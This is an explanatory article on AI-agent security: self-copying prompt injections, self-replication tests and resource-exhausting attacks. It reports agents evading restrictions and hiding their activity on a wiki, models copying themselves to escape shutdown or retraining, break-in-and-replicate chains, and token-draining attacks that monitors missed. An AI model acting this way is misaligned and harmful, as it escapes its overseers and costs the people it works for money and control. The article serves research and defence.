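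The tests may also underestimate the danger. Papadopoulos and colleagues used a fairly basic method to develop their messages, and their agents had little time and few tools. Larger networks can also behave differently from small tests. Microsoft found that Claude Sonnet 4.5 was nearly immune to prompt injection in a simulated marketplace, but that even GPT-5 struggled in a larger network, where single malicious messages spread between agents. The blog post *What Red-Teaming Misses When Agents Talk to Each Other* describes the larger network as a live internal platform with more than 100 continuously running agents, each representing a person. Microsoft's own security testers introduced the messages.

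In June 2026, while training GPT-5.6, OpenAI found self-copying messages using GPT-Red, an automated attacker that searches for prompt injections that work on OpenAI's models. *AI版蠕虫攻击现身* (CBINEWS, 2026), a Chinese trade report, describes an email that got an assistant to answer in Spanish and quote the entire email, including the hidden instruction, in its reply. Other examples used files and the workplace chat service Slack. The vulnerable models were GPT-5.4-mini and GPT-5.5. OpenAI says it knows of no such attacks outside its training environments, and it now trains new models to resist them. *OpenAI's GPT-Red Finds Self-Replicating Prompt Injections* (Cross, 2026) cites outside commentators who want companies also to limit which agents can write to email and files. This would reduce the number of contacts between agents as well as the chance that an attack succeeds.

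### Has there been an outbreak?

Researchers have found no clear case of a self-copying message spreading from agent to agent in deployed systems. In the most systematic search, Papadopoulos and colleagues examined 1.4 million Moltbook posts published up to 18 March 2026. They removed one large spam campaign that made up half of the posts, then used keywords and an AI model to narrow the rest to about 2,000 apparent attempts by some 400 authors.

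Several attempts looked successful at first. In one, a message asked agents to post in a particular forum, remember the request and repeat it in every future post. Some agents complied, but seven accounts with closely synchronised timing, probably run by one person, had written most of the posts. When those accounts stopped, the other agents soon stopped too. In terms of R, the seven accounts had many contacts, but the other agents had almost no success in spreading the message further.

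A mock religion called Crustafarianism came closer. Agents kept posting about it for a while after its main promoter slowed down, but it was also popular with people, so human owners may have spread some of it. The search would have missed subtle messages that used none of the keywords, and it did not cover private company networks. On Moltbook, an attacker also has little need for a self-copying message, because any post can reach any agent and flooding the site is easier. Such a message would be more useful inside a company, where an outsider may be able to reach the agent with the payment key only through several other agents.

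The nearest known case outside a test network involves OpenAI's agents. 极客公园's *互联网最古老的恐惧，被AI复活了* (2026), a Chinese technology article that draws on a Reuters report, reports that two researchers found more than 15,000 edits by AI agents on DseWiki, a German-language wiki for programmers. The activity dated back to May. The agents used the wiki as a message board to share ways to cheat on tasks, get round OpenAI's restrictions and hide what they were doing. OpenAI calls the incident a "misalignment", according to Collins (2026) in *OpenAI hid AI agent hijacking of German wiki forum for weeks*.

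The agents visited a shared board, and the article doesn't describe a message that told each reader to copy it, so this was not an outbreak like those in the experiments. In June, however, the wiki's administrator began deleting the pages that held the agents' messages, in alphabetical order. The agents made backup copies, and on 19 June one of them told the others to look for a page whose name began with "ZZZ".

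## Tests of whether AI agents can copy themselves to new machines

OpenAI's agents could save their messages to a new wiki page, but the models that wrote those messages stayed on OpenAI's computers, where the company could switch them off. An agent that copied its model to outside computers would be much harder to stop. Researchers have tested for this ability since 2023. By 2026, several models that anyone can download could break into a poorly protected server, install a working copy of themselves and start it. In tests so far, no copy has broken into well-defended machines and kept itself running for months.

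### What an independent copy needs

The workshop's purchasing agent rents its language model from a provider. It could copy its files and keys to a second server, but that copy would stop working as soon as the provider blocked the key. To run independently, a copy needs its own set of model weights, the billions of numbers that a model learns in training. Companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic keep the weights of their best models secret, so an agent would have to steal them. Other developers publish theirs, and an agent that runs on one of these open-weight models can download another copy.

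The copy also needs a computer that can run the model, usually one with GPUs, the processors that do most AI calculations. The agent can rent such a computer or break into one. It then has to install the weights and the software that runs them, along with the harness, the program that connects the model to its tools. To stay in operation, the copy must survive restarts, avoid discovery and, on a rented machine, pay the rental bills.

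Some evaluators score these stages separately, while others require an agent to complete the whole sequence. This choice greatly affects the score, because an agent that passes each of four stages half the time will complete all four in only about 6% of attempts.

### Early tests of the separate stages

In *Evaluating Language-Model Agents on Realistic Autonomous Tasks*, Kinniment, Sato and colleagues (2023) gave four simple agents 12 tasks related to what they called "autonomous replication and adaptation". The agents completed only the easiest tasks. The researchers warned that the results were weak evidence about the next generation of models.

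RepliBench, which the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) published in 2025, has 20 families of tasks that cover obtaining resources, copying model weights out of a secured computer, installing them elsewhere and staying in operation. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best model tested, passed 15 of the 20 families. The pass mark was lenient: a model needed a better than 50% chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts, which a 7% success rate per attempt just meets. Agents could rent cloud computers and copy weights past simple security, but they struggled to pass identity checks and set up lasting installations. RepliBench did not test whether an agent could do everything in sequence.

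AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* found that measured replication ability rose from 5% in 2023 to 60% in 2025, according to the summary in *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (Air, Volkov and colleagues, 2026). *SOCK* (Raizada, Chavarria and colleagues, 2025) proposed grading persistence on a separate scale, since a copy that runs once may be gone after the next restart.

### Is copying files enough?

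Pan, Dai and colleagues (2024) at Fudan University in Shanghai tested self-copying from start to finish in *Frontier AI systems have surpassed the self-replicating red line*. They gave two open-weight models, Meta's Llama 3.1 70B and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 72B, a command line and the goal of replicating themselves. A trial succeeded if a separate copy with the same functions was running at the end. Success rates ranged from 50% to 90%. The agents could also copy themselves to avoid a shutdown and make copies that went on to make more copies.

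The group then extended the work to thirty models from eight families in *Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention* (2025). Some of the models that copied themselves had only 14 billion parameters, small enough to run on a good home computer. Qwen 2.5 32B copied itself in 70% of trials.

Critics found the result unimpressive because the agents already had access to the machine and their own files, so they only had to copy a folder, start a program and fix the errors. System administrators do this every day, and computer viruses copied themselves long before language models existed. The Fudan researchers answer that nobody gave the agents the steps. The agents planned the work, identified what was missing and solved the problems themselves, which the researchers take as evidence of "self-perception" and "situational awareness".

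The critics are right that a short script would do the copying more reliably, and an agent can copy a folder without any notion of a self. But a script stops at the first missing component its author didn't foresee, whereas an agent can look for a way around it. The later tests are more informative because they include more obstacles.

### Breaking in first

Air and colleagues, at the AI safety group Palisade Research, required the agent to break into the second machine, which ran a web application with one security flaw. The agent had to find the flaw, obtain login details and install a complete model and harness. A run succeeded if the new copy answered a request. The Qwen models copied themselves. Claude and GPT agents had no access to their own weights, so they installed Qwen3.5-122B instead.

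| Model | Runs | Runs in which it didn't refuse | Working copies, as a share of those runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-35B | 26 | 25 | 0 (0%) |
| Qwen3.6-35B | 31 | 31 | 4 (13%) |
| Qwen3.5-122B | 124 | 47 | 9 (19%) |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 59 | 48 | 16 (33%) |
| Claude Opus 4 (May 2025) | 36 | 36 | 2 (6%) |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | 43 | 37 | 6 (16%) |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | 40 | 36 | 29 (81%) |
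| GPT-5 (August 2025) | 50 | 47 | 0 (0%) |
| GPT-5.1 (November 2025) | 127 | 85 | 0 (0%) |
| GPT-5.4 (March 2026) | 82 | 36 | 12 (33%) |

These percentages exclude refusals. Counting them lowers GPT-5.4 to 15% and Qwen3.5-122B to 7%. Excluding refusals makes sense for measuring ability, because anyone can train them out of an open-weight model. Rewording the request as a hacking exercise or a safety test also prevented some refusals.

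Claude improved almost entirely at the steps after the break-in. Opus 4 gained full control of the target in all 36 of its runs, but it transferred the weights in only eight and got a working copy in two. Opus 4.6 transferred them in 35 of 36. Models have improved since then, so 81% is probably too low for the best ones today, at least on targets this easy.

Air and colleagues also point out that the small Qwen3.6-27B matched GPT-5.4. However, Qwen handed the installation to a fresh sub-agent and moved its own fairly small weights, while GPT-5.4 did everything in one session and had to move a much larger model.

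In a separate demonstration, the researchers started Qwen3.6-27B on a server in Canada with a single prompt. It broke into a server in the United States and started a copy of itself there. That copy did the same on a server in Finland, and the copy in Finland did the same in India. Each target had a different flaw, and the three steps took 2 hours and 41 minutes without human help. This shows that a copy can make further copies, but a single chain doesn't show how often they succeed. In the more controlled version with Qwen3.5-122B, copies succeeded in 9% of runs at the second step and 6% at the third.

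The targets were easy to attack. Each had one simple flaw and no monitoring, the application stored login details where the agent could find them, and the agent knew the target's address. Jamieson O'Reilly, an offensive security specialist quoted in Futurism's *Be Fruitful and Multiply*, compared such environments to "soft jelly" and expected much less alarming results in a company with even moderate monitoring.

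*AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms* (2026) partly addresses this objection, although it still used a test network. Its agent also ran on open-weight models that fit on a single GPU, but it started without assumptions about the network's layout or weaknesses. It spread across Linux, Windows and internet-connected devices through flaws that are common in company networks, and used the captured machines to run its models.

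### Fifteen television boxes

GPU servers are expensive and fairly rare. In *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter*, an Anthropic study published on 12 October, Zhou and Freeman (2026) asked whether AI models could use cheap household devices instead. The study's experiments tested different things, but news reports tended to conflate them.

In one experiment, the researchers bought 15 Android TV boxes for about $55 each and split Google's Gemma 4, a 26-billion-parameter model, across them. Each box held a few layers and passed its results to the next. People set up the system, so the experiment shows only that the hardware can run such a model. The model ran at 0.39 tokens a second, so a 2,000-token plan would take nearly an hour and a half.

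In another experiment, a model with 9 billion parameters tried to get a language model running on nine types of hardware and succeeded on eight. 爱范儿's *AI学会“寄生繁殖”了，Anthropic用15台破电视盒子养活大模型* (2026), a Chinese technology article, calls this the most underestimated stage, because each unfamiliar device produces its own errors and one mistake is enough to stop the copy.

The third experiment tested the whole sequence on eight cloud computers that imitated Android devices. GLM-5.2, a large open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, reached all eight in four of five trials and seven in the other, according to 量子位's *Claude团队又搞事* (2026). The model it installed was much weaker than GLM-5.2 itself, with only 8 billion parameters. None of the smaller models tested completed the sequence, and the models that could were too big to run on the devices.

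Zhou and Freeman expect small models to reach GLM-5.2's level by the end of 2026 if they keep improving at their historical rate. The forecast relies on a general index of ability, which may not track this particular skill. Palisade's results make the forecast more believable, because a 27-billion-parameter model has already broken into a server and copied itself, though onto a powerful machine of a familiar kind. Copies may also learn from one another. When small models left notes for their successors, the success rate on the installation task rose from 45% in the first generation to as much as 84% in later ones.

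Gregory Kurtzer, the founder of the Rocky Linux operating system, replied that the experiment "was engineered to succeed" and still did not show what its title claims (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic says small AI models could soon copy themselves onto everyday devices*). He objects that the researchers' own software launched the agents, that the agents had orders to spread, and that the target devices required no password. Zhou and Freeman concede much of this. They call the results an upper bound and write, "We don't yet have a full rogue replicator" (Saxton, 2026, *A language model on the computer that runs my lights*).

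Kurtzer's weakest point is probably the one about the missing password. Kimwolf, a network of hijacked devices, mostly cheap TV boxes and routers, had more than two million devices at its peak and broke into them without a language model. The point about orders is stronger, because a model that can spread when told to may never try to without being told.

### Copying without being told to

Some tests have checked whether agents copy themselves without being told to. In one of the later Fudan experiments, agents came across a file announcing that the old version of the system would be permanently shut down, and some then copied themselves elsewhere.

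Air and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Zhang and colleagues in which more than half of the models tried to replicate under operational pressure. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026), from the Shanghai AI Laboratory, describes similar tests. An agent has to keep a service available while demand changes or, in a newer version, while an automatic process keeps shutting down parts of the service. Starting more copies is a normal way to keep a service running, so an agent that does this may only be doing its assigned task. The copying becomes worrying if the agent ignores a quota or hides the copies.

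Models tried to copy themselves most often when researchers had given them a reason to leave. In 2024 Greenblatt and colleagues trained Claude 3 Opus on documents saying that Anthropic would retrain it to comply with harmful requests. When given the opportunity, the model tried to copy out its weights in 35% to 80% of trials, compared with 0.5% in the control condition. AISI, by contrast, saw no spontaneous attempts in its evaluations, even as the models became much better at replication.

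There is also no report that the agents that broke into Hugging Face tried to move their own model, perhaps because a copy would not obviously have helped them pass their test. But an agent could try to get more machines even if it didn't care about its survival. 80,000 Hours' *Landmark new METR report* argues that training rewards models for pursuing a task by whatever means they can find, and extra computing power is often a useful means. If so, the chance of unprompted copying depends heavily on whether copying would help with the task.

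### What would limit the number of copies

Air and colleagues think the main obstacle outside the laboratory would be finding servers that have suitable GPUs, can be reached from the internet and are easy enough to break into. If a copy succeeds one time in three, it needs to find more than three such servers, on average, for the number of copies to grow.

Household devices are far more numerous but much weaker. If a worm took over two million boxes like those in the Kimwolf botnet and ran one copy of a model across every 15, it would have about 133,000 copies. Zhou and Freeman estimate that together the copies would have about as much computing power as 40 H100s, a standard data-centre GPU. At the rental prices that Air and colleagues give, a criminal could hire the same power for $100 to $160 an hour. The network would be hard to remove, but it would not be a cheap way to get a powerful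 AI system.

Copies are also easy to notice because they are so large. The weights of Qwen3.5-122B take up about 119 gigabytes, and uploading them over the workshop's 100-megabit-a-second internet connection would take more than two and a half hours. Watkins, one of the security experts in Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds*, expects such transfers to stand out on a monitored company network. This is a good defence for a furniture workshop, but less so for AI companies and cloud providers, which have the GPUs and where people move large models around all day.

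An agent that rents machines has to pay for them and often prove its identity. A server with one A100, an older GPU that can run Qwen3.6-27B, costs $1 to $2 an hour, or roughly $700 to $1,450 a month. The purchasing agent's budget would cover one such copy until someone reviewed its spending. An agent without a budget would have to earn or steal the money and pass the identity checks that agents struggled with in RepliBench. The 2026 worm avoided both problems by breaking into machines, but this gives each victim a reason to look for the intruder.

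Air and colleagues put the time for one replication at 30 to 60 minutes and cite a median of 10 days for companies to detect an intrusion. Police can often take down an ordinary network of hijacked computers by seizing the servers that control it. If every copy has its own model, there are no central servers to seize, and the copies may be in several countries. The Decoder, a technology news site, reports that Palisade's team expects this to be a "jurisdictional nightmare". Defenders can still fix the flaw that the copies use to spread, but many cheap TV boxes no longer get security updates.

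### METR's argument from 2024

In *The Rogue Replication Threat Model*, published in November 2024, METR argued that populations of self-copying agents could earn money, for example through online fraud, use it to buy or rent computing power, and hide in many small clusters that the authorities would struggle to find. METR saw no decisive barrier to large-scale growth. The best agents of the time still failed important stages of this process, so the argument was about what more capable agents could do. It was based mostly on estimates of markets and law enforcement.

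Two years later, the technical part of the argument looks stronger, because an agent no longer needs to steal the weights of a capable model. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reports that GLM-5.3 could build complete, sophisticated attacks on software by itself, and that simple techniques got past its safeguards in 64% to 100% of simulated tests. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues work for Anthropic, a competitor of the model's developer, Z.ai, but the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation also rated the model's hacking ability highly.

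There is much less evidence for the economic part. The main tests of 2026 involved stolen computing power, and none required an agent to support itself by fraud or honest work. They also lasted hours, so they provide little evidence about whether copies could hide for several months from people looking for them.

METR has since studied a version of the problem in which an agent needs neither stolen weights nor income. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) describes an assessment, carried out with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, of whether agents could start "rogue deployments" inside those companies. An agent there is already close to the most capable models and the machines that run them, so it avoids the difficulty of moving large weights across the internet, which gives everyone else some protection.

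AI companies have given replication less weight in their safety rules. Anthropic's policy originally made it a threshold for stronger safeguards, but the 2024 version reduced it to a checkpoint, and the 2026 version dropped it from the thresholds. OpenAI moved it to a research category in 2025, so it no longer delays releases. GPT-5, released that year, failed in all 47 runs that it didn't refuse. GPT-5.4, released seven months later, succeeded in a third of its runs.

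## Agents that exhaust computing resources and money

An agent that copies itself to other people's machines uses computing power its owner hasn't paid for, but agents can also exhaust resources without copying themselves. An attacker can overload a platform by sending it an agent that needs a lot of computing power, or cause a legitimate agent to waste its own owner's computing time and money. An agent can also get stuck in a loop by accident. Operators can rarely tell from the logs which of these has happened, because in every case the logs show an agent with valid credentials doing a lot of work.

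### Overloading the host

In 1999 Jansen and Karygiannis warned that agents could overload one another as well as their host. A malicious agent might draw another into a conversation that never ends, or one so elaborate that the victim can do nothing else. An agent can refuse messages from strangers, but it has to process each message to find out who sent it, so an agent that pays for processor time also pays to process the messages it rejects.

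The mobile-agent system at Dartmouth College limited how much processor time an agent could use in total, how many children it could start and how often it could move. Gray and colleagues admitted in 1998 that an agent could still do five kinds of damage:

- run in a tight loop and take processor time as fast as the machine supplies it
- flood the local agent server with requests
- flood the local network with requests to servers elsewhere
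- take all the available virtual memory
- keep the disk so busy that other programs have to wait for it

Apart from the memory attack, these attacks depend more on how fast an agent uses a resource than on how much it uses. If an agent allowed ten minutes of processor time uses it all at once instead of spreading it over a day, everyone else on the machine has to wait. Gray and colleagues wrote that the attacks were not hard to prevent, but that it was hard to do so without artificially reducing performance. For example, if each agent is limited to a tenth of the processor, an agent running alone leaves nine tenths idle. A better system would share out whatever is free at each moment. That required more support from the operating system and a policy for dividing the resources. Gray and colleagues considered the choice of policy an open question.

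Language-model agents have the same weakness, but an attacker can exploit it with a written request instead of a program. In *Autonomy Comes with Costs*, a 2026 USENIX Security paper, Luo, Dai and colleagues tested 20 popular open-source agents that run as web services. Their tool, AgentDoS, writes requests in ordinary language, measures how much memory and disk space the agent uses, and revises the requests until the agent stops responding. It found 36 previously unknown flaws in 16 of the 20 agents. Fifteen of the flaws now have entries in CVE, the public catalogue of software vulnerabilities.

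The flaws differ in how long the agent keeps the resources it uses. The agent frees some memory after each answer, so an attacker has to exhaust it with a single request. Conversation history stays until the session ends and can grow with every exchange, and some files stay permanently. One agent limited the time for each download and the number of exchanges in a session but never deleted the downloaded files, so they accumulated across sessions until the disk was full. Its developers forgot to limit total use, which the Dartmouth system did limit, though it did not limit the speed of use.

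Luo and colleagues explain that developers keep so many files and results because they can't predict which ones a later request will need. Stricter limits also have a drawback, since an agent that reviews scientific literature may fail if it can't download all the papers.

The researchers gave each agent only the minimum hardware it required, or 4 gigabytes of memory and 10 gigabytes of disk space if its developers had named no minimum. The flaws are real, and developers confirmed several of them, but a company with larger machines would take longer to run out of resources than the test agents did. A disk a hundred times larger takes about a hundred times as long to fill, which gives somebody a chance to notice.

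### When the bill is the target

Cloud computing made many services harder to overload. In serverless computing, a developer uploads a small function and the cloud provider runs it whenever a request arrives. If a million requests arrive, the provider runs as many copies as it needs and charges the developer for the running time. A flood of false requests may therefore leave the developer with a very large bill even if the service keeps working.

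In *Denial of Wallet*, Kelly, Glavin and Barrett (2021) defined a denial-of-wallet attack as the deliberate, continual triggering of serverless functions until the victim's money runs out. The term was already in use, including in an OWASP report on serverless security, and the idea is older. *A Comprehensive Review of Denial of Wallet Attacks in Serverless Architectures* (2025) cites a 2008 blog post by Hoff on "economic denial of sustainability" in the cloud. But in 2021 Kelly and colleagues knew of no publicly recorded denial-of-wallet attack, so they inferred from other attacks what one might look like.

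They expected the most effective attacks to be slow. A steady trickle of requests looks like growing popularity and eventually costs the victim as much as a sudden flood, which is easy to spot. In their main scenario, a company uses this attack against a start-up that threatens its business. The start-up pays to serve the false customers and may borrow money to expand. When the attacker stops, the false customers disappear and the start-up still has to repay any loans.

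Limiting the number of requests caps the bill, but once an attacker has used up the limit, real customers can't use the service. Kelly and colleagues point out that this turns the attack back into denial of service. The owner of an agent faces the same dilemma: if the workshop caps what its purchasing agent may spend on tokens, an attacker can use up the allowance and stop the agent from ordering varnish.

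Running up a victim's computing bill can take fewer requests with an agent than with a serverless function. Each run of a serverless function costs very little, so an attacker has to trigger it many times. An agent decides how many steps a task needs, so a single request can start a long and expensive run. The attacker may not have to send that request, and can instead tamper with something the agent uses and wait for a legitimate user to make a routine request.

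### Why long runs cost so much

A language model doesn't remember earlier calls, so each call has to include the conversation so far: the instructions, the agent's earlier steps and whatever its tools returned. Some providers store the conversation on their side, but they still charge for processing it again. Zhang, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Persistent Billable State*, give a formula for the total. If the first call reads P tokens and each step adds T more, then N calls read

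N × P + T × N(N − 1)/2

Suppose the first call in a run of the purchasing agent uses 3,000 input tokens and each later call uses 1,000 more than the one before. Ten calls use 75,000 tokens in total, while a hundred use 5,250,000, which is seventy times as many. At $3 per million input tokens, the price behind the Claude Sonnet 4.6 figures in *Clawdrain* (Dong and Lu, 2026), the short run costs about 22 cents and the long one $15.75.

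Providers often charge less for text that they have recently processed and still hold in a cache. Suppose the discount is 90%, and only the newest text in each call costs the full price. The ten calls then cost as much as 18,300 full-price tokens (about 5 cents), and the hundred calls as much as 616,800 (about $1.85). The discount saves a lot of money, but ten times as many calls still cost 34 times as much.

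The cost per call stops growing when the conversation fills the model's context window. The software then has to shorten the conversation, and later calls each cost roughly the same. With a 200,000-token window, each call would cost up to 60 cents before discounts.

An owner could avoid most of this cost by deleting old tool results, but the agent often needs them. Zhang and colleagues tested deletion with models from two providers on 12 tasks that depended on earlier results. The agents completed at least ten of the tasks with the full history and two without the old results.

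### The right answer at many times the length

*Beyond Max Tokens* (Zhou, Zheng et al., January 2026) describes an attack that leaves the agent's final answer intact. The attacker controls a tool that the agent already uses. The tool leads the agent through unnecessary, very wordy steps before it returns the correct result. Earlier attacks of this kind tried to make the model write one extremely long reply, so the maximum reply length limited the damage. This attack gets round that limit by spreading the work over several calls.

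The researchers tested six models on 464 queries. Without the attack, the agents wrote an average of between 87 and 1,298 tokens per query, depending on the model and the set of tasks. The attack raised this to between 57,255 and 90,298. The increase ranged from 66-fold for Seed-32B to 658-fold for Mistral Large.

That tenfold difference between the models has little to do with how well they resisted, since the longest average output under attack was less than twice the shortest. Mistral Large had the largest relative increase mainly because its normal answers were so short.

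The attack worked and the agent still answered correctly in 76% to 96% of the queries. Without the attack, the agents answered correctly 84% to 100% of the time. An owner who checked only the agent's answers would probably not notice the attack before the bill arrived.

Other users of the same hardware would notice the attack sooner, because their own tasks would slow down. The researchers ran 25 queries at once on a machine with eight powerful GPUs. For one model, the attack raised the energy used on one set of tasks from 5.6 to 3,159 watt-hours. The memory that GPUs use to keep track of conversations was less than 1% full at its peak without the attack, and 35% to 74% full with it. Harmless tasks on the same machine ran at about half their normal speed. A company that runs models on its own hardware may therefore lose much of the capacity it has paid for, even if it gets no bill for tokens.

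Delay can also be the main damage, since a shopping agent that takes several minutes to put one item in the basket is of little use even if it picks the right item. *OTora*, a paper from the 2026 machine-learning conference ICML, describes attacks on agents that shop, handle email or operate a computer. These attacks increased the models' written reasoning up to tenfold and slowed the agents by a similar factor, with almost no loss of accuracy.

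### From an emulator to a real agent

Beyond Max Tokens used an emulator, a simplified imitation of an agent in which the tools returned prepared results and each task needed only one tool. Dong and Lu tested a malicious extension on a complete installation of OpenClaw with three commercial models. The first version of their study, published in March 2026, found an increase of six to seven times, according to Zhang and colleagues. The revised version found an increase of 2.7 to 16.4 times. The table gives the highest and lowest results from the emulator and the results for the most demanding attack on OpenClaw.

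| Study and model | Where the agent ran | What the researchers counted | Normal | Under attack | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beyond Max Tokens, Mistral Large | Emulator | Output tokens | 87 | 57,255 | 658× |
| Beyond Max Tokens, Seed-32B | Emulator | Output tokens | 1,298 | 85,037 | 66× |
| Clawdrain, Gemini 2.5 Pro | OpenClaw | Input tokens | 13,337 | 218,697 | 16× |
| Clawdrain, Claude Sonnet 4.6 | OpenClaw | Input tokens | 60,593 | 310,394 | 5× |
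| Clawdrain, DeepSeek V4 Flash | OpenClaw | Input tokens | 54,011 | 154,844 | 3× |

Much of the gap comes from the choice of baseline. OpenClaw sends its instructions and information about every installed extension with each call, so even a harmless request to Claude cost about 19 cents at list prices, nearly all of it for input. If an attack made Claude write an extra 57,000 tokens during such a request, it would add 86 cents at $15 per million output tokens, the same rate used for the 19-cent figure. The total would be between five and six times the normal bill. In the emulator, about the same amount of extra text counted as a 658-fold increase because the researchers compared only the model's output.

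Real agents can also avoid writing the long text that the attack demands. The OpenClaw agents had a command line, and some wrote short scripts to produce the text. Gemini's output never exceeded 1,273 tokens in the median run, but the model still read 16 times as much as usual because it had to reread the whole conversation at each additional step.

Claude did worst in one sense, because under the most demanding attack it used about $1.01 worth of tokens instead of 19 cents and didn't return the expected result. Dong and Lu class this as a costly failure. It would annoy the owner more than an expensive success but would also be easier to notice.

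The dollar figures are upper limits because they ignore discounts for cached text, and between 91% and 95% of the models' input under this attack came from the cache. If cached text cost a tenth of the normal price, Claude's fivefold increase in input would raise its input cost about threefold. Gemini's input cost would still rise 16-fold, because the cache supplied the same share of its input in normal use as under attack.

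Clawdrain is the better guide to what an attack might cost an OpenClaw user, but it covers only one agent platform and compares attacked requests with typical ones, not with the same task carried out step by step. The attack also requires the victim to install the malicious extension first. Results for an agent with fewer built-in instructions, a more obedient model or no command line could be closer to those from the emulator.

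### Paying again for the same text

Zhang and colleagues studied what happens when a tool that the owner has already approved starts returning padded results. They first ran a small test using the same task and tool in every session. When only the tool's first result contained padding, about 400 tokens of it, the agent read about 400 more tokens on each of the next three calls than in a normal session. When every result contained the padding, the excess grew from 404 tokens to 812 and then 1,214.

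The main experiment consisted of 243 runs with six families of models. In the worst run, the agent read 14,293 times as many tokens in total as in its first call. This ratio exaggerates the excess because it compares the whole run with one call rather than with a normal run. Even the purchasing agent's harmless hundred-call run reads 1,750 times as many tokens as its first call.

Zhang and colleagues could calculate a price for only some runs. Among these, the attacked runs cost 82 cents on average and $3.40 at most, while the most expensive normal run cost 2.5 cents. The ratio between attacked and normal costs is approximate because only nine normal runs had a price, and they involved a different task.

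Most of the cost came from keeping the agent busy for longer. The bluntest attack on Llama 3.3 70B ended within two rounds in all nine runs, and the agent read 23 times as much as in its first call. With an attack that began less conspicuously, it read 386 times as much. In a separate test, Zhang and colleagues fixed every session at four rounds and accounted for cache discounts. The attacks then added at most 31% to the cost, and one added almost nothing. An attack therefore costs the owner much less when the agent gives up early, although owners usually want agents to persist.

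A single $3.40 session is a small expense, but an agent that handled a hundred such sessions a day would cost its owner more than $10,000 a month, compared with at most $75 for the same number of normal sessions. Zhang and colleagues don't estimate how often attackers could take control of an approved tool or explain why they would. The attacker earns nothing from the wasted tokens, so the most likely motives are the ones Kelly and colleagues discussed, such as revenge, extortion or harm to a competitor.

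It is also unclear who should fix the problem. Zhang and colleagues reported it to the maintainers of a widely used software kit for the Model Context Protocol, a standard for connecting agents to tools. The maintainers closed the report, replying that the application running the agent has to decide how much of a tool's result goes back to the model. Zhang and colleagues agree, because only that application has information about the task, the budget and whether another call is about to follow. For the workshop, this makes whoever built its purchasing agent responsible, not the makers of the tools or the model.

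### Blocking a whole team

An attack can also spread through a group of agents and stop them from working. Zhou, Li and colleagues (2025), in *CORBA*, tested a message that makes an agent repeat a useless reply and pass the message on to other agents. The blocked agents keep using computing power, which the owner must pay for even though they produce nothing useful.

The researchers used two open-source frameworks, AutoGen and Camel, and ran ten trials in each setting. In teams of three, where every agent could read every message, the attack blocked between 63% and 100% of the agents on average. In teams of ten it blocked between 30% and 92%, depending on the model and the framework. When six agents talked freely, it blocked nearly all of them within 20 turns.

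A cruder attack, which ordered agents to repeat an action and tell others to do the same, sometimes did better. In one set of five-agent teams, it blocked 74% of the agents, compared with 22% for the new attack. The new attack did clearly better when agents could reach only their neighbours, because it kept renewing itself as it travelled. It blocked 57% to 98% of agents in that setting, compared with 32% to 82% for the cruder attack.

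The main tests used GPT-4o-mini, GPT-4, GPT-3.5 Turbo and Gemini 2.0 Flash, which are now old, so the percentages may not apply to current models. The researchers also counted blocked agents, not tokens or money. Still, the results show how one message can shut down a team of agents through their own communication. The owner would at least find out quickly, because a blocked team stops delivering work.

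### Why the monitors missed it

The monitors in these experiments mostly looked for harmful content, and the attacks contained little of it. In *Beyond Max Tokens*, the researchers asked the model itself whether it should abort suspicious behaviour, and gave the full record of each run to two models trained to recognise unsafe content. Each of these monitors flagged fewer than 3% of the attacked runs. They caught an older attack, which distracted the model with irrelevant puzzles, far more often. The new attack presented its extra steps as part of the task, so they didn't look out of place.

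A filter that looks for unusual text did no better. Such filters measure how predictable text is to a language model, because many attacks on models contain strange strings of characters. The text in this attack was as predictable as an ordinary tool description.

In *CORBA*, a monitoring model rated how dangerous the messages between agents were. It stopped fewer than a quarter of the attacks. Its instructions mentioned violence, pornography and "various safety hazards", which gave it little basis for flagging a message that was only repetitive.

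Checks on the tools themselves can fail for a different reason. When an owner approves a tool, the agent may use it, but the approval doesn't limit how much text the tool may return later or how often the owner will pay for the agent to read it. In most of the attacks that Zhang and colleagues tested, the tool's name and description stayed exactly as the owner had approved them.

People may not notice either. In one successful attack that Dong and Lu recorded with Gemini, the agent made nine extra calls to the model and took 56 seconds longer than usual. A user who saw these calls appear in a chat window might become suspicious, but some terminal programs show only a short progress message, and a scheduled task shows nothing while it runs.

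Counting tokens can reveal such attacks, because a query that normally produces 87 tokens stands out when it suddenly produces 57,000. The monitors failed because they judged what the agents wrote, while the damage came from how much the agents wrote and read. Counting would work less well against an attacker who raised the amount slowly, or on tasks whose length naturally varies a lot.

Adding another model to check the agent can also give attackers a new target. Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2026) found in *From Shield to Target* that attackers can trap such a guardrail in long chains of reasoning, denying service to the agent it protects.

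### Loops without an attacker

*Bounded Autonomy* lists an attack in which a tool keeps returning errors or timeouts, and the agent keeps retrying or changing its plan without making progress. A supplier's broken website can accidentally have the same effect. The agent can't easily tell a temporary fault from a permanent one, and retrying is often right, because an agent that gives up at the first error may lose an hour of good work.

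Gray and colleagues warned in 1998 that badly programmed agents could accidentally do significant damage, even on a closed network with trusted users. On 4 July 2026, agents accidentally overloaded OpenAI's package server. Zhang and colleagues cite earlier research documenting agents that overran their budgets.

Storage can also run out gradually, as ordinary use adds data that an agent never deletes. Luo and colleagues examined such data in five well-known agents. About 38% of the places where the agents stored it belonged to tools such as downloaders, and the other 62% held logs and similar records for the developers. In one agent, the model's output accumulated so slowly that filling the storage would have taken more than 24 hours of continuous use. The researchers considered this impractical for an attacker, but an agent that runs all year could fill its storage through ordinary use.

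A stuck agent that uses a metered model can become expensive within a day. Suppose the purchasing agent can't load a supplier's page and retries once a minute, sending a full context window of 200,000 tokens each time. At $3 per million tokens, each attempt costs 60 cents and a day costs $864. A 90% discount on everything it rereads would bring that down to about $86. If the loop starts on a Friday evening and nobody checks the account until Monday morning, the workshop pays for two and a half days of failed attempts.

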